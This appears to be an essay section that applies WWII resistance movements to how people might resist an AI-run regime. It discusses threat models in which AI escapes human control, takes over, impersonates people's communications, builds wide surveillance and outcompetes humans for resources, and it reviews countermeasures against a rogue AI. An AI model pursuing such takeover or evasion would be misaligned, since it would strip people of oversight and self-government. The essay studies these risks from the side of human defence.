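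Outside help most clearly made resistance movements more effective, though it often brought few supplies. On 19 June 1944 Field Marshal Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, announced that guerrillas were endangering his supply routes. Airdrops to Italy were still small at the time. On the night of 20 June, just before a major Soviet offensive, partisans in Belarus derailed 147 trains. Moscow could concentrate so many attacks at the right moment because it controlled the partisan movement.

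Training could also help. *Teaching from experience* (2020) examines civil wars between 1975 and 2010 and finds that rebels did better if their foreign instructors had fought in a successful rebellion. Instructors and radio messages giving the date of an attack added almost nothing to the weight of deliveries, so that weight is an incomplete measure of outside help.

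## What the wartime cases imply for resistance to an AI-run regime

Every movement that SOE and OSS supplied had allies in places the occupier did not control. Even the Malayan guerrillas, who fought for three years with almost no deliveries, knew that Japan was at war with Britain and America. Opponents of a regime run by AI systems, or by a few people ruling through them, might have no such allies. It is unclear whether people could still organise against such a regime if it controlled a country, or the whole world.

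Applying the wartime cases to an AI-run regime is inference, because no historical case involves such a regime and few researchers have studied how people might resist one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing AI from escaping human control, but very little on what to do afterwards. The published arguments mostly concern whether people would keep enough bargaining power to resist, and whether governments could stop a rogue AI.

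### How people could lose their bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its police and army, and those people can refuse orders, stand aside during an uprising or overthrow the government themselves. If AI systems did this work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. The closest existing example is a state that can use oil revenue to keep its elites and army loyal without depending much on taxpayers.

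This argument holds even without a coup or an AI that seeks power, because companies and governments could hand AI one job after another as it came to do each one better or more cheaply. AI could also give the state far wider surveillance, autonomous military units and the ability to predict unrest and stop it early. People would then no longer have revolution as a last resort.

According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), AI could also let a few people control a population without enlisting millions of functionaries. Totalitarian regimes have often been vulnerable when a dictator died, but opponents of an AI ruler might never get that opportunity.

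Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as bank customers do when a false rumour starts a run that ruins the bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause serious social conflict long before AI was able to rule. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider opposition but think it would be difficult. Companies that profited from replacing workers, for example, could spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion.

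The wartime cases support the point about expectations, since volunteers and lenders came forward as the Allied armies advanced. But expectations could also help an AI-run regime, because fewer people would join the resistance if they thought the regime would last for ever.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents AI as a danger to authoritarian states, because their rulers might be unable to control it and because automation would leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. These people would be natural recruits for a resistance movement but, like the French draft evaders, they would need food, leaders and money.

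*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must also explain why every means of correcting it would fail.

### What governments could do against a rogue AI

One possible correction is action by a government that is still independent. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, assumes that a rogue AI has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. It examines three things the United States might do alone and at short notice, and finds no reliable solution.

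The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, buildings would protect many computers. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack, and the pulse could hurt people more than the AI by destroying the electricity and communications people needed to fight it.

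Shutting down the Internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete, because it has many alternative connections. A capable AI might also find its own routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the Internet. The third option is to release other AI programs against the first, which Vermeer considers more promising but highly speculative.

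Officials might not know who they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

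A resistance movement would have far fewer resources than these officials. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The study's pessimistic findings therefore apply mainly to one country acting suddenly on a global scale. The study suggests that partners who had planned together before a crisis would have more options. SOE's organisers in France likewise needed months of preparation before they could receive many weapons.

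### What could replace an outside sponsor

The effect on a resistance movement would depend heavily on how much territory the regime controlled. In the table, partial control means at least one independent state remains, and worldwide control means none does. The last two columns are inferences.

| What sponsors provided | Wartime example | Partial control | Worldwide control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | Norwegians trained in Scotland and escaped to Sweden | Available across a border | Hiding places only |
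| Production | Allied factories made guns and ammunition | Available abroad, if deliveries could get through | Old stocks, theft and small workshops |
| Secure communication | SOE supplied radios and codes | Possible, with a high risk of impersonation | Mostly couriers and meetings |
| Money | London sent cash and guaranteed loans | Available if resisters could spend it unnoticed | Gifts, barter and theft |
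| An approaching army | The Allies landed in Normandy | Possible, if a state was willing to fight | None |

People could probably hide from a worldwide regime for some time. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND study which found that people are so numerous, adaptable and dispersed that an AI would have great difficulty killing them all. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But survival is much easier than resistance. The advance party at Vemork survived the winter, but could not attack until more men and explosives arrived from Britain.

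Secret production would depend on what the regime left for people to buy or steal. If people still worked in factories and shops, a resistance movement might steal parts and buy chemicals, as the Polish Home Army did. This would be much harder if machines ran the factories. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which would leave less to divert.

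An AI-run regime would probably have its greatest advantage in communication. A small German staff imitated SOE's Dutch agents for more than a year and a half. AI systems could presumably imitate far more people at once, including their voices and what they knew about each other. The personal questions that F Section used to expose false agents would then be less reliable. Meeting in person would be safer but slow, and groups that communicated only by courier would struggle to attack on the same night.

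Money might become less useful even before the regime controlled the whole world. London's banknotes were hard to trace, but if all payments were electronic, the regime could watch or block them. A government in exile guaranteed the loans to the Dutch fund. Under worldwide control no such government could guarantee loans, so a lender would have to believe that the resistance could win by itself.

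An allied army would be the hardest form of support to replace. Without one, resisters could not safely hold ground, as the defeats in the Vercors and on Monte Grappa showed. They would probably have to wait for the regime to weaken from within, perhaps because its human rulers quarrelled or its AI systems worked against each other. An organised movement could then seize weapons, as the Yugoslav and Greek guerrillas did when Italy surrendered. But the wartime cases don't show how likely a worldwide regime is to break up.

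### An independent state or a rival AI as sponsor

If an AI-run regime controlled only part of the world, an independent state could do much of what Britain and America did for the wartime resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would be strong enough. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in control, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. The independent state could adopt AI just as quickly to keep up, but its people might then lose control too.

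A foreign state would also need a reason to risk helping the resistance. Britain and America were already at war with the occupiers, but a state at peace with an AI-run neighbour would have to fear retaliation. Sweden became more helpful as Germany weakened. If an AI-run regime kept growing stronger, its neighbours might become less helpful each year.

A rival AI might be a more capable sponsor, but people would have trouble controlling it. Vermeer discusses a "hunter/killer" AI that would find a rogue AI on infected computers and remove it. The restrictions that kept such an AI obedient to people could also make it lose. Its best advantage would be computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to take over scattered machines one at a time. Under a worldwide AI regime, people would no longer control the data centres, so the hunter/killer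 would not have this advantage.

A rival AI might also help people for reasons of its own. It could then stop supporting them when that suited it, as the British did with Mihailović, or make a deal with the regime. Even if it won, people would have to live with it. Malaya's communists later fought their British sponsor, but people who had relied on an AI to win their war might have no similar way to oppose it.

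### Surveillance and the need for human workers

The wartime occupiers never had enough people to watch everyone, so they relied on local police, informers and officials. Some of them helped the resistance, as Danish policemen did, and others deliberately ignored it. Automated guards and inspectors would make mistakes too, but resisters could not win them over by appealing to patriotism or pity. This is perhaps the strongest reason to think that the wartime cases make resistance look easier than it would be under an AI-run regime.

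An occupier's need for labour also protected some civilians, such as the villagers in Belarus whom the Germans needed to repair the railway. A regime that could repair everything with machines would not have this reason to spare civilians. But it also would not need to draft workers, as the Germans did in France, where the draft drove people into hiding.

The best reason for optimism is that AI still depends on people. AI Impacts points out that people run the power grid and make the chips that data centres need, and that much of their knowledge is unwritten and passes between engineers through experience. An AI that killed them would destroy the system that kept it running. It might learn to do their work, but it could not be confident that it had succeeded until it had tested its whole supply chain.

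That argument is about extermination, but it also implies that workers could bargain by refusing to work. They would have the most power if the regime needed many of them. If it needed only a few thousand specialists, it could pay or threaten them and ignore everyone else, much as an oil state can keep its army loyal without pleasing the public.

How long AI will need human workers is disputed. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it plausible that a population of AI systems able to survive and grow indefinitely without people will exist within five to ten years. Timothy Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, believes this might never happen. The two discuss their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a joint interview that covers the limits of today's humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down.

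Whether a resistance movement should wait depends partly on how long the regime would need human workers. Waiting made sense for Norway's Milorg because Germany was getting weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND's work on extinction, argues that people who had lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it needed. If that is right, and Cotra is right about self-sufficiency, people would have their best chance early, while the regime still needed workers and some states remained independent. They would also have to act before the danger was widely obvious, which would make recruiting harder. If Lee is right, workers could keep some bargaining power for much longer, and a movement would lose less by waiting.
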